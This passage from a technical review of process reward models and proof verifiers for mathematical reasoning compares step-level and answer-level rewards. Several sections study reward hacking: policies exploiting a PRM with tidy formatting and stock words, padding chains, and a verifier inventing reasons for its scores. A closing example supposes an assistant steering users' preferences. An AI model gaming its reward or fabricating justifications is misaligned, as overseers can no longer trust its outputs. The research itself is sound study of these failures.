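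Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the strongest PRM on ProcessBench, scored 78.3% on that benchmark's first-error task but only 37.3% on Hard2Verify. The second figure is uncertain because the published percentages are consistent with a test on about 100 solutions, only 18 of them without errors, but the small sample can't explain a 41-point drop. Hard2Verify's problems were harder, its solutions came from stronger models, and many of its steps belonged to proofs instead of calculations. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these differences contributed to the drop.

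Pandit and colleagues also compared how often three of the models correctly judged steps in their own solutions with how often those steps were right. The models' accuracy in judging steps was nearly always higher, which they take as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. This is a weak test, because a verifier that accepts every step agrees with the annotators on exactly the steps that are right, so its judging accuracy would already equal the share of right steps.

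### Scores in 2026

In August 2026, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, published step-level scores on Hard2Verify for newer models:

- GPT-5.4: 83.9%
- Claude Opus 4.6: 73.7%
- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 71.2%
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 69.5%
- GLM-5.2, the best single open-weight model they tested: 69.4%.

Although developers have since released stronger models, the top score had hardly moved in ten months. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3% with the benchmark's original prompt, about the same as GPT-5. The other models are harder to compare with their predecessors because the researchers tested them with their own prompt, which accepts only specific, well-documented defects. This prompt may make models less likely to report vaguer problems, which could explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro even though it is probably better at mathematics.

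### The cost of requiring every step to pass

If a verifier wrongly rejects a fraction f of correct steps, and these false alarms are independent, it accepts a sound solution of n steps with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 2% and n = 50,

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so it rejects about 64% of sound 50-step proofs. At 10 steps it rejects 18%, and at 100 steps 87%. To reject no more than 5% of sound 50-step proofs, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step.

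This is the product rule from the section on approximately valid steps, applied to the checker's mistakes instead of the solver's. Here too, the result depends on whether the mistakes are independent. If all the false alarms fell in the same few proofs, the verifier would reject only 2% of proofs.

In practice, a verifier's false alarms cluster in some solutions. On Hard2Verify, where solutions average about nine steps, GPT-5 accepted 94.4% of correct steps. If its false alarms were independent, it would have accepted 59% of sound solutions, but it accepted 86%. The Qwen PRM accepted 89.5% of correct steps and 56% of sound solutions, compared with the 37% expected under independence. This may be partly because many false alarms occur in solutions that contain an error elsewhere, so rejecting those solutions is correct anyway.

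Requiring every step to pass also makes flawed solutions easier to catch. A solution with five wrong steps fails if the verifier rejects any one of them. GPT-5 rejected 79% of wrong steps but 94% of flawed solutions.

### Repeated review

A verifier that overlooks a mistake on one reading may notice it on another. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore reject a proof if any of several reviews finds an error. To see why this might beat a majority vote, suppose each review independently has a 30% chance of catching the flaw in a bad proof and a 2% chance of rejecting a good one.

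| Rule for rejecting | Flawed proofs missed | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 70% | 2% |
| At least two of three reviews object | 78% | 0.1% |
| Any of three objects | 34% | 6% |
| Any of 12 objects | 1.4% | 22% |

Voting makes the verifier miss more flaws, because the reviews that overlook a flaw outnumber the one that finds it. Pessimistic verification, which rejects a proof if any review reports a flaw, catches nearly all the flaws but rejects many more sound proofs.

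Majority voting has worked poorly for finding errors in experiments. Pandit and colleagues took majority votes over as many as 16 quick reviews by gpt-oss-20B and found no meaningful gain, while letting the same model think for longer raised its score from 60% to 71%. Wang, Singh and colleagues found that a majority vote among several models did badly because the models seldom flagged exactly the same step. Pooling everything any of them flagged worked about as well as having them discuss their findings. With discussion, three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120B reached 82.3%, 13 points above the best single copy. The run cost $12.35, compared with $79.13 for one pass by Claude Opus 4.6.

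Repeating a full review 12 times wastes effort on proofs with obvious mistakes. Huang and colleagues' *progressive* version works as follows:

1. Review the whole proof.
2. If no error turns up, split the proof in half and review each half separately, with the full text available for context.
3. If there is still no error, split the halves again.
4. Stop and reject as soon as a round finds an error.

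Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. The table shows balanced F1 for whole proofs and token use relative to a single review.

| Method | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 78% (1×) | 52% (1×) |
| 12 reviews, any objection rejects | 87% (12×) | 77% (13×) |
| Progressive, three rounds | 85% (2.4×) | 79% (3.8×) |

On IMO-style proofs, GPT-5-mini rejected 84% of flawed proofs with the progressive method, compared with about 68% for a single review, a figure inferred from the published scores. The progressive method also lowered the share of sound proofs it accepted from 92% to 86%.

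Some of the extra false alarms pointed to real errors that the benchmark's human graders had missed. Huang and colleagues read 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini had rejected a proof that the graders had passed. The model had found a critical error in 10 of them and a minor one in 6, and its objection was nonsense in the other 4. For the much weaker Qwen model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The researchers were judging their own method, but they published the cases. If other benchmarks contain similar mistakes, a strong verifier loses marks for finding real errors, which may partly explain why scores on Hard2Verify have stalled near 85%.

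The calculation above also assumed that reviews fail independently, but repeated reviews by one model tend to miss the same errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a specific error. After eight reviews by GPT-5.4 mini, about 40% of the known errors were still undetected. Eight independent reviews would miss only about 6%, even if each had just a 30% chance of finding a given error. On 16 AI-written research proofs that experts had refereed, a single review by GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, and further reviews found almost no others.

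Changing what the model reads helped more. Barkallah and colleagues had a model rewrite each proof as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and check every module on its own. One olympiad solution had proved that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma wrongly treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2. With the two claims side by side in a short module, the verifier detected the mismatch. On the refereed proofs, one pass of this method found 66% of the errors, and its objections were correct about as often as before (77% against 76%). The rewriting can introduce or remove errors, so an extra step may compare the new version with the original.

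### Do verifiers have to be large?

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested two leading models and four smaller open ones in April 2026 on olympiad proofs that experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged only from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the smaller models were much more likely to give different verdicts when asked the same question three times.

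Most of the gap in accuracy came from smaller models accepting flawed proofs. Sometimes a model repeated the faulty reasoning and agreed with it. Other times it filled in a missing argument and then passed the proof. Sun's step-elaborating agent had a rule against this. Naik and colleagues made use of the habit by prompting the model to repair the proof and reject it if it needed repairs.

The wording of the prompt mattered for every model. One that demanded a strict step-by-step check made models reject so many sound proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. No single prompt found every kind of error either. The strictest, which told gpt-oss-120B to presume that the proof was wrong, led it to the right error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs, while 12 prompts between them found 137. (Other language models identified the errors and matched them to the verdicts, so these counts are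 approximate.)

Rejecting a proof whenever any of these prompts flagged an error would have rejected too many valid proofs. The final system therefore makes 12 calls using eight different prompts, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls mark it valid. This raised Qwen3.5-35B, a small model, from 75.5% to 85.2% on one benchmark of competition proofs, about the level of the leading large models. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times did not work as well, presumably because the same prompt tends to miss the same errors.

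A prompt that works well on one benchmark may not suit another. Naik and colleagues' system improved results on all three of their datasets, but *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) reports that prompts tuned for ProcessBench and Hard2Verify did not transfer well between benchmarks. Changing the form of the question can also help one model and hurt another. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first step marked "wrong" as the first error, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-error score rose from 52.5% to 62.8%, but the ByteDance model's fell from 45.2% to 33.6%.

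### Where the error began

A verifier may notice a mistake only when its consequences appear. Suppose the solver who wrote 5x = 6x − 7 then gets x = 7 and a denominator of 14, and concludes "7/14 = 2/5, as required". The last line is false, so a verifier that had accepted the wrong equation might report the error there, although correcting that line would not repair the solution.

PRO, a method from *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tries to trace such errors to their origin. It asks a language model whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether it properly supports the next. Where the two answers conflict, PRO breaks the passage into smaller pieces and checks again. It then lists up to five steps where the error might have started, rewrites each in turn, and tests whether the rewritten step fits its surroundings. The model uses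 the results to choose the most likely origin.

The paper offers a proof that checking a step only against earlier steps cannot be enough, but the proof relies on treating a step as suspect when it fails to support the next one. If a step follows from everything before it and the next step does not, the error is in the next step. By the induction argument in the section on valid arguments, a perfect checker working forwards would stop at the first unsound step. Looking ahead is useful because real checkers are imperfect, and a false consequence can alert them to a mistake they missed.

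The September 2026 results fit this explanation. On sums arranged in triangles, PRO was slightly worse than a forward-only method for the smallest triangles (98.4% against 99.4%) and clearly better for the largest (56.5% against 46.6%), where errors could spread further. In medical reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B located 40.0% of errors with PRO, up from 27.6%, but recognised only 71.1% of correct chains, down from 81.8%. A doctor using it would therefore find more real mistakes but also spend more time checking correct reasoning.

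## Does rewarding steps train better reasoners than rewarding answers?

Rewarding steps usually makes a model's steps more reliable, but it only sometimes improves answers, and a badly chosen step reward can make both worse. Rewarding answers alone improves answers but may make the steps less reliable. The effect of rewarding steps depends heavily on where the step scores come from and whether the model can learn to exploit them.

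### The first two comparisons

Uesato and colleagues ran the first broad comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. In the purest outcome-based arm, they gave the model only five worked examples in its prompt, sampled 96 solutions to each problem, trained the model on those with the right answer, and repeated the cycle. In other arms, they first trained the model to imitate human-written solutions. At test time, they again sampled 96 solutions to each problem and chose which to submit using either a majority vote on the answer or a reward model.

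| Training | Chosen by | Wrong answers | Trace error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rewards | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer rewards | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then answer rewards | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| ORM rewards | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then ORM rewards | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
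| Imitation, then PRM rewards | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained with answer rewards and models trained by imitation gave almost the same number of wrong answers, although an answer key supplies one to four tokens per problem and a human solution supplies hundreds. Their trace error rates differed much more. In one solution with the correct total, the outcome-trained model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day".

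The researchers emphasise the contrast between a trace error rate of 12.4%, which they call the best for reinforcement learning on answers, and 3.8% for their best process-based method. But the process-based model had also learned from human solutions, and a model that imitated those solutions and then trained on answers alone had a rate of 3.7%. Imitation and a reward model to choose among solutions therefore account for the whole improvement, and rewarding steps during reinforcement learning did not measurably lower the rate further. The rates are also rough, since the 12.4% would be 2.1% if a step counted as wrong only when both human readers rejected it, and 22.8% if one reader's objection were enough.

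Although the ORM was trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right, its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. Training a policy on the ORM's scores instead of the answer key lowered the trace error rate from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any human step labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

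Sound steps also seemed to make it easier to tell which answers to trust. When the system declined to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest reward-model scores, the error rate on the rest fell about fivefold for the imitation-trained model, from 14.1% to 2.7%, compared with about threefold for the model trained on answers alone.

Lightman and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a PRM or an ORM is better at picking a correct answer from many samples. On MATH competition problems, their PRM chose a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, clearly beating both the ORM and majority voting, and the gap widened with more samples. On 234 problems from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

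The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a controlled version with smaller models. They used the large PRM in place of human graders and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

- a label for each step, up to the first mistake
- one label for the whole solution, which passed only if the large PRM accepted its steps
- one label for the whole solution, which passed if the answer matched the key.

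Step labels gave the best results at every training set size, and labels from the answer key gave the worst. The large PRM's whole-solution labels remove most false positives, so the gap between their results and the answer key's shows how much false positives hurt an ORM. Step labels still did better than the PRM's whole-solution labels, which suggests that knowing where a mistake is helps even when the whole solution is labelled correctly.

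### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Uesato and colleagues found little difference in answer accuracy between outcome and process supervision, while Lightman and colleagues found a large one. The results conflict less when we compare similar experiments from the two studies, in which reward models chose among finished solutions. In Uesato and colleagues' earlier study, switching from an outcome reward model (ORM) to a process reward model (PRM) reduced wrong answers only from 14.8% to 14.1%.

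Several features of that study would keep the gap small. Its PRM started as a copy of the ORM and was then trained on 1,560 labelled solutions, while the later PRM was trained on about 75,000. The word problems were easy enough that a right answer usually meant right steps, so the outcome labels already contained most of the information in the step labels. The earlier PRM was used to choose among 96 solutions, and the later one among as many as 1,860. Lightman and colleagues point to their stronger base model, larger supply of feedback and harder problems.

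The two studies also support process supervision with different measurements. In the 2022 study, human readers checked the steps of solutions that had the right answer. In the 2023 study, a script checked the final answer of the solution that the PRM had chosen, so the 78.2% doesn't measure how often the chosen solutions were sound.

Only the 2022 study used step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, and this improved the answers slightly. For models first trained to imitate human solutions, with answers chosen by majority vote, 17.6% of answers were wrong after training on PRM rewards, compared with 20.2% after training on answer rewards. Training on ORM rewards gave a similar error rate of 17.8%, so the improvement did not depend on human step labels.

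### DeepSeek-R1 and the case for rewarding answers

In January 2025 the company DeepSeek-AI released R1, a reasoning model trained largely by reinforcement learning on answers. Its developers had tried PRMs early on and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises their reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
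- A learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", which means that the policy finds ways to score well without doing the task well.
- Retraining the reward model adds work.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that a learned reward becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. For reasoning problems, the developers used fixed rules instead. An attempt at a mathematics or coding problem earned 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*).

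The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training uses the same advantage to raise or lower the probability of every token in an attempt. If one of the right attempts contains two sign errors that cancel, training reinforces the errors as strongly as the valid steps.

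Nature Asia (2025) reports that R1-Zero, a version that learned without any worked solutions, scored 77.9% on a mathematics benchmark, while R1 itself scored 79.8%. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. The models also began to check and reconsider their own work, although the training did not specifically reward this. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called the model "quite influential".

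R1 showed that a model can become very good at finding answers without step labels. But its benchmark scores count only answers, so they don't show how many of the chains were sound. R1-Zero's chains were also hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the developers added a reward for sticking to one language, and accepted a slight loss of performance because people preferred the result. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, they also used learned reward models in a later stage of training on general tasks, once the model's reasoning was well established. They objected to learned rewards for reasoning, but did not claim that steps are unimportant.

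### What answer rewards do to the steps

Chess is a good test of that distinction because a program can check a player's analysis as well as the chosen move. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (May 2026), the researchers first trained models to imitate 10,000 fixed-format analyses built from the output of the chess engine Stockfish. Each analysis compares three candidate moves, listing for each any capture or check, a likely continuation and the player's chance of winning.

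The models then trained by GRPO on positions from 50,000 puzzles. One version earned rewards only for its format and its chosen move. The other, which the researchers call verifiable process supervision, had the total reward

format + quality of the move + λ(w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K)

Each r is a score from 0 to 1 for one kind of claim, such as the winning chances, and λ sets how much the claims matter overall. The weights w shift during training towards the kinds of claim the model still gets wrong most often. A program extracts and checks the claims, so that part of the reward uses no learned scorer. The researchers ran a similar experiment on GSM8K, where the program checked arithmetic.

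| Model and measure | Imitation only | Then answer rewards | Then answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, best move found | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Average error in winning chances (0 to 1) | 0.310 | 0.452 | 0.218 |
| Chosen move has the highest stated chance | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, best move found | 21.5% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| Average error in winning chances (0 to 1) | 0.346 | 0.732 | 0.286 |
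| Chosen move has the highest stated chance | 97.8% | 31.2% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, right answers | 44.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| Correct arithmetic | 63.8% | 65.8% | 90.5% |
| Answer matches the chain's conclusion | 82.1% | 62.1% | 88.9% |

In all three models, rewarding answers greatly improved the answers, and adding step rewards made almost no further difference. Step rewards changed the reasoning much more. After training on moves alone, the Llama model contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions. It might give one move an 87% chance of winning and another 60%, then recommend the second. That step is invalid even if the second move is actually the best.

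The paper's table shows that answer rewards slightly improved arithmetic on GSM8K, although the abstract says they degraded it. Agreement between the reasoning chain and the answer fell.

A model is expected to improve on the checks that its reward includes, so the researchers also asked three language models to rate the chess analyses from 1 to 5. They compared two versions of Qwen3-8B that found the best move about equally often, and the step-rewarded version scored 3.42 against 2.58. But only the step-rewarded version had also imitated the 10,000 structured analyses, so some of the difference may come from the format.

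The checks also don't establish that a step is valid. "3 × 4 = 12" passes the arithmetic check even if the problem calls for adding 3 and 4, and an accurate estimate of the chance of winning passes even if the model had no reason for it. Checking whether the final choice agrees with the analysis gives the strongest evidence about validity, because it tests an inference and not just a fact.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses another test of whether a chain supports its answer. A second model reads the question and the chain and tries to predict the answer. If it can't, a reader probably couldn't follow the reasoning to the answer either. The researchers found that rewarding correct answers does not guarantee that the reasoning is verifiable or causally important.

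### When a model exploits its step scores

A PRM can be good at choosing among finished solutions and still be a bad reward for reinforcement learning, because it overrates some kinds of text. When the PRM only ranks finished solutions, these errors matter only if such text appears among the samples. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce high-scoring text, so the policy moves towards whatever the PRM overrates.

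Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, tested this with GRPO. They wanted step scores because when every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards equal their average, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts will fail all eight attempts in a group about 85% of the time. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got no reward on 45.6% of the MATH problems.

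The simplest remedy is to replace the answer reward with the product of the PRM's step scores. This table shows the effect on the small model's answers, in per cent.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| PRM product only | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| PRM product, only when every attempt fails | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

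Training on the PRM product made the small model much worse. In a separate run on especially hard problems, the PRM's scores rose quickly while the number of right answers stayed close to zero. Every method got few right answers on these problems, so that result alone is weak evidence against training on the PRM. But the policy's solutions averaged 0.51 from the PRM it had trained on and only 0.03 from an independent PRM, which suggests that the policy had learned what raised that particular PRM's scores. Its solutions followed a neat step-by-step format and repeated certain stock words, but contained basic mistakes.

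The larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, didn't collapse. It scored 61.0% on MATH-500 when rewarded with the product of PRM scores and 61.7% with answer rewards. Exploitation is a risk, but even a crude use of PRM scores doesn't always cause it.

Agrawal and colleagues propose VeriGate, which trains on the answers alone when a group contains both right and wrong attempts, and uses the PRM when all the attempts are wrong. To calculate each step's advantage, VeriGate adds the PRM's scores for that step and all later ones, subtracts the group's average sum, and divides by the standard deviation. The policy therefore gains nothing from a trick that raises all these sums by the same amount or multiplies them by the same positive number.

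That protection is incomplete because padding does not change every sum equally. If the scores are positive, a chain of ten steps worth 0.5 each totals 5 from the first step onward, while a chain of four steps worth 0.9 each totals 3.6. A policy may therefore still increase its reward by padding.

Most of the effect came from the gate, since adding it to the PRM product was enough to restore the small model's accuracy. The gain over answer rewards was modest. The paper reports an average improvement of about 20% for the small model, but that figure is an average of relative gains, and the AMC result dominates it. Across the six benchmarks, average accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for the small model and 1.6 for the larger one.

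VeriGate also does nothing about false positives. When a lucky solution appears among failures, the gate turns the PRM off and rewards the lucky solution in full. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Posterior GRPO, a method for code that does the opposite and rewards the quality of the reasoning only when the final program is correct. A policy then gets no reward for persuasive reasoning if its program fails, and a correct program with sound reasoning gets more reward than one that is correct by luck.

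Fixed checks avoid the weaknesses of a learned scorer, but a policy can also exploit them if they measure the wrong thing. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K using a program that compared the number in each step with the numbers in a reference solution. It tested answers on 1,319 problems and, on 45 of them, also checked the chains for contradictions and unsupported jumps.

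| Reward | Right answers | Logically well-formed chains |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Answers only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 60% |

Step rewards gave the best answers but the worst chains. According to the abstract, step rewards led to higher step validity, but the table in the paper contradicts this. The reward credited matching numbers without checking how one line led to the next, which can explain why the model wrote long chains that repeated calculations and contradicted themselves. If the score is the share of the model's own steps that match, repeating a correct line can raise it, for example from two correct steps out of four to three out of five. The penalty for chains much longer than the reference evidently wasn't enough to prevent this.

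These results come from one training run per reward, and the 22% and 40% are only 10 and 18 of 45 chains. The reference solutions also gave the step-rewarded model information that the answer key didn't contain, which may be why its answers were better.

Rewarding a chain for how it looks can also make it less informative about the model's behaviour, because the model may learn to keep doing what the scorer penalises without writing it down.

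### Marking a chain against a rubric

A general-purpose PRM has to recognise good reasoning about any problem. Mang and colleagues, whose work on miracle steps appears earlier, made the task easier by giving the scorer a separate rubric for each problem. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the rubrics, which require, for example, that a solution check the conditions of each operation and justify the links between steps, and which are meant to accept any valid method. Gemini then marked many solutions from 0 to 10, and they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the marks.

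This scorer was better than a published PRM at finding false positives, with an F1 score of 0.69 against 0.38. But 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were still false positives.

The researchers then repeated the answer-rewarded model's training run, on about 9,000 problems, and changed only the reward, using the rubric scorer's mark instead. On AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts per problem, this raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 57.9% to 83.9%. The share with at least one right answer with sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

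Here, rewarding the reasoning improved both the answers and the steps. Among the remaining false positives, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer, more detailed solutions that leave more room for small errors. They argue that the model wasn't simply padding its work, because longer solutions were less likely to pass verification. But this doesn't rule out padding, since hard problems produce both long solutions and failures, and the policy was rewarded by the rubric scorer, not the verifier.

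It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from rewarding reasoning itself. Gemini could solve the problems, and its rubrics gave the small model some information about how to solve them, whereas an answer key contains only a number. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the value of the rubrics from Gemini's ability. Gemini also judged the final solutions, although a human check found no sign of bias towards the rubric-trained model. The scorer stayed fixed throughout the 200 training steps, and in a longer run the policy might have learned to exploit the scorer's weaknesses.

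### A verifier that has to justify its criticism

DeepSeek-AI returned to learned rewards in November 2025, ten months after deciding not to use PRMs for R1. Shao and colleagues worked in stages to train the proof verifier described in the first section.

1. They collected 17,503 proof problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them as 1, 0.5 or 0.
2. They trained the verifier to list a proof's problems and match the mathematicians' score. If that score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.
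3. They noticed a loophole. For a flawed proof, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing the reasons for it.
4. They had mathematicians grade the verifier's criticisms, and trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the problems it lists are real and justify the score.
5. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that a correct score with made-up reasons earned little.

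On held-out proofs, the average grade for the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The loophole in stage 3 is the same false positive problem, but in the verifier, so the researchers had to supervise its reasoning too.

The verifier then supplied rewards for a proof-writing model. That model writes a proof and a critique of the proof, and earns

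0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score) × (quality of the critique)

If the critique is sound, a correct proof with a correct self-assessment earns a reward of 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model admits its flaws and 0 if the model calls it perfect. The model therefore earns more by admitting a mistake than by hiding it, and more still by fixing it. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

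As the proof writer improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to spot, and a fixed verifier would miss more of them, so the researchers kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. To label a proof, they ran the verifier many times and had the meta-verifier check every problem it reported. If the meta-verifier upheld enough of the reviews with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it upheld none of the reported problems, the proof got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

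This directly addresses the worry that policies outgrow their reward models, but it requires the retraining that R1's developers had wanted to avoid. There is also a risk that the proof writer and the verifier miss the same mistakes, because the proof writer started each round as a copy of the verifier. A proof with such a mistake would get a score of 1, and training would then teach both models to accept the mistake.

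Human graders checked the system's proofs independently. With a large amount of computation, the system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, when the best human score was 90. For each problem, it kept a pool of proofs, reviewed each one 64 times and rewrote the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 reviews. Every proof that experts judged complete had passed all its reviews. The experiment didn't include a matched model trained another way, so we can't say how much the step-sensitive reward contributed. It does show that reinforcement learning guided by a learned verifier can produce excellent proofs if developers keep correcting the verifier.

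### Learning to check steps from answers alone

Step labels may not be necessary for training the checker either. TIPS, the method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), trains a language model to judge solutions. The model writes out its reasoning, labels each step and gives a verdict on whether the final result is right. Its reward is 1 if that verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels.

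Training on about 3,200 solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score for finding the first error on ProcessBench from 60.3% to 85.2%. A process reward model with 72 billion parameters, trained on step labels, scored 78.3%, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9%. The improvement depended on the model writing out its reasoning before giving its labels. Training raised a related model's score by 13.9 points when it could reason first, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give its labels immediately.

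The researchers explain this with information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. Let D be the correct verdict, Y the correct step labels, Z the judge's written thoughts, and R what the judge can tell before it writes anything. H stands for uncertainty and I for information, meaning the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the judge's verdicts are wrong with probability P, then

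I(Z; Y given R) ≥ H(D given R) − h(P) − H(D given Y and R)

where h(P) is the uncertainty of an event with probability P. The argument has two parts.

1. Before the judge writes, its uncertainty about the verdict is H(D given R). Afterwards it can be at most h(P), because the judge is wrong only with probability P. The thoughts must therefore contain at least the difference in information about D.
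2. Some of this could be information about D that has nothing to do with the steps, but no more than H(D given Y and R), the uncertainty that would remain if we knew every step label. The rest must be information about the steps.

If a judge starts with no idea of the verdict and ends up right 90% of the time, and correct step labels would fully determine the verdict, then the judge's thoughts contain at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the steps. False positives weaken this guarantee because a solution with a wrong step can still reach the right answer.

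The guarantee is also limited because the verdict is yes or no, so the bound can never exceed one bit. A judge could supply that bit by detecting only whether there is an error somewhere. In a six-step solution, the first error may be in any of six places or absent, and if all seven possibilities are equally likely, identifying the right one takes about 2.8 bits. So the theorem doesn't explain why the judge learned to locate errors so well, which probably depends on habits the model had before training.

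Results from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct support this reading. The model soon became better at judging answers, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then got worse. A version first trained on R1's reasoning chains improved at both tasks.

Better step checking barely improved the choice of answers. When the trained judge picked one of eight solutions, it was right 73.3% of the time on average, compared with 72.8% before training and 67.8% for a majority vote. TIPS trains a judge rather than a solver, so it doesn't show that answer rewards make a solver's own steps more valid.

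Other methods combine process and outcome supervision. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes PRIME, which derives step scores from answer labels and updates its scorer as the policy changes. It also describes RL Tango, which trains a solver and a step-checking verifier together, using outcome rewards for both. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) treats a solution as a path through good and bad states. When step labels exist, training compares the predicted states with them directly. When only the outcome is known, the model estimates how each change of state affects the chance of a good outcome and learns from those estimates.

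### Outside mathematics

Step scores that work for mathematics don't necessarily work elsewhere. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, tested three published PRMs on AI agents that analyse data by writing and running code. Using the PRMs to choose among several attempts worked no better than majority voting. The PRMs missed mistakes that produced no error message, such as a map that lacked a zone the agent's output described as drawn. They also penalised useful exploration, as when an agent guessed the name of a column, got an error and corrected itself.

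One process reward model (PRM) can run its own code to inspect the data, and it gives separate scores to correct steps, correctable errors and fatal errors. A policy trained with its scores reached 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two sets of data-analysis questions, and beat policies trained on outcomes alone. These figures measure results, not the soundness of the analysis.

Another way to limit exploitation is to ignore the agent's account of its work. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (November 2026) uses a verifier that checks each intermediate product against specified inputs without reading the surrounding reasoning. Each product that passes adds to the reward for the step that made it, and a step with nothing to check gets no added reward. A persuasive explanation can't raise this score, but the verifier also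 can't detect a bad inference unless it leads to a bad product.

Mathematics may also make answer rewards look safer than they are. Uesato and colleagues point out that faulty reasoning usually makes a model less likely to reach the right number, so rewarding the right number also encourages good reasoning to some extent. In other tasks, bad conduct can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might learn to steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judged each action on its own merits, the assistant would get no reward from the later change in preferences.

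## Is learning from outcomes harder in theory?

Outcome data are nearly as informative as step data when the outcome is a sum of step rewards and the data cover the situations that matter. With poor coverage, outcome data can be exponentially worse. If the outcome is only whether the answer matches a key, no amount of outcome data shows whether the steps were valid.

### Reasoning as a series of decisions

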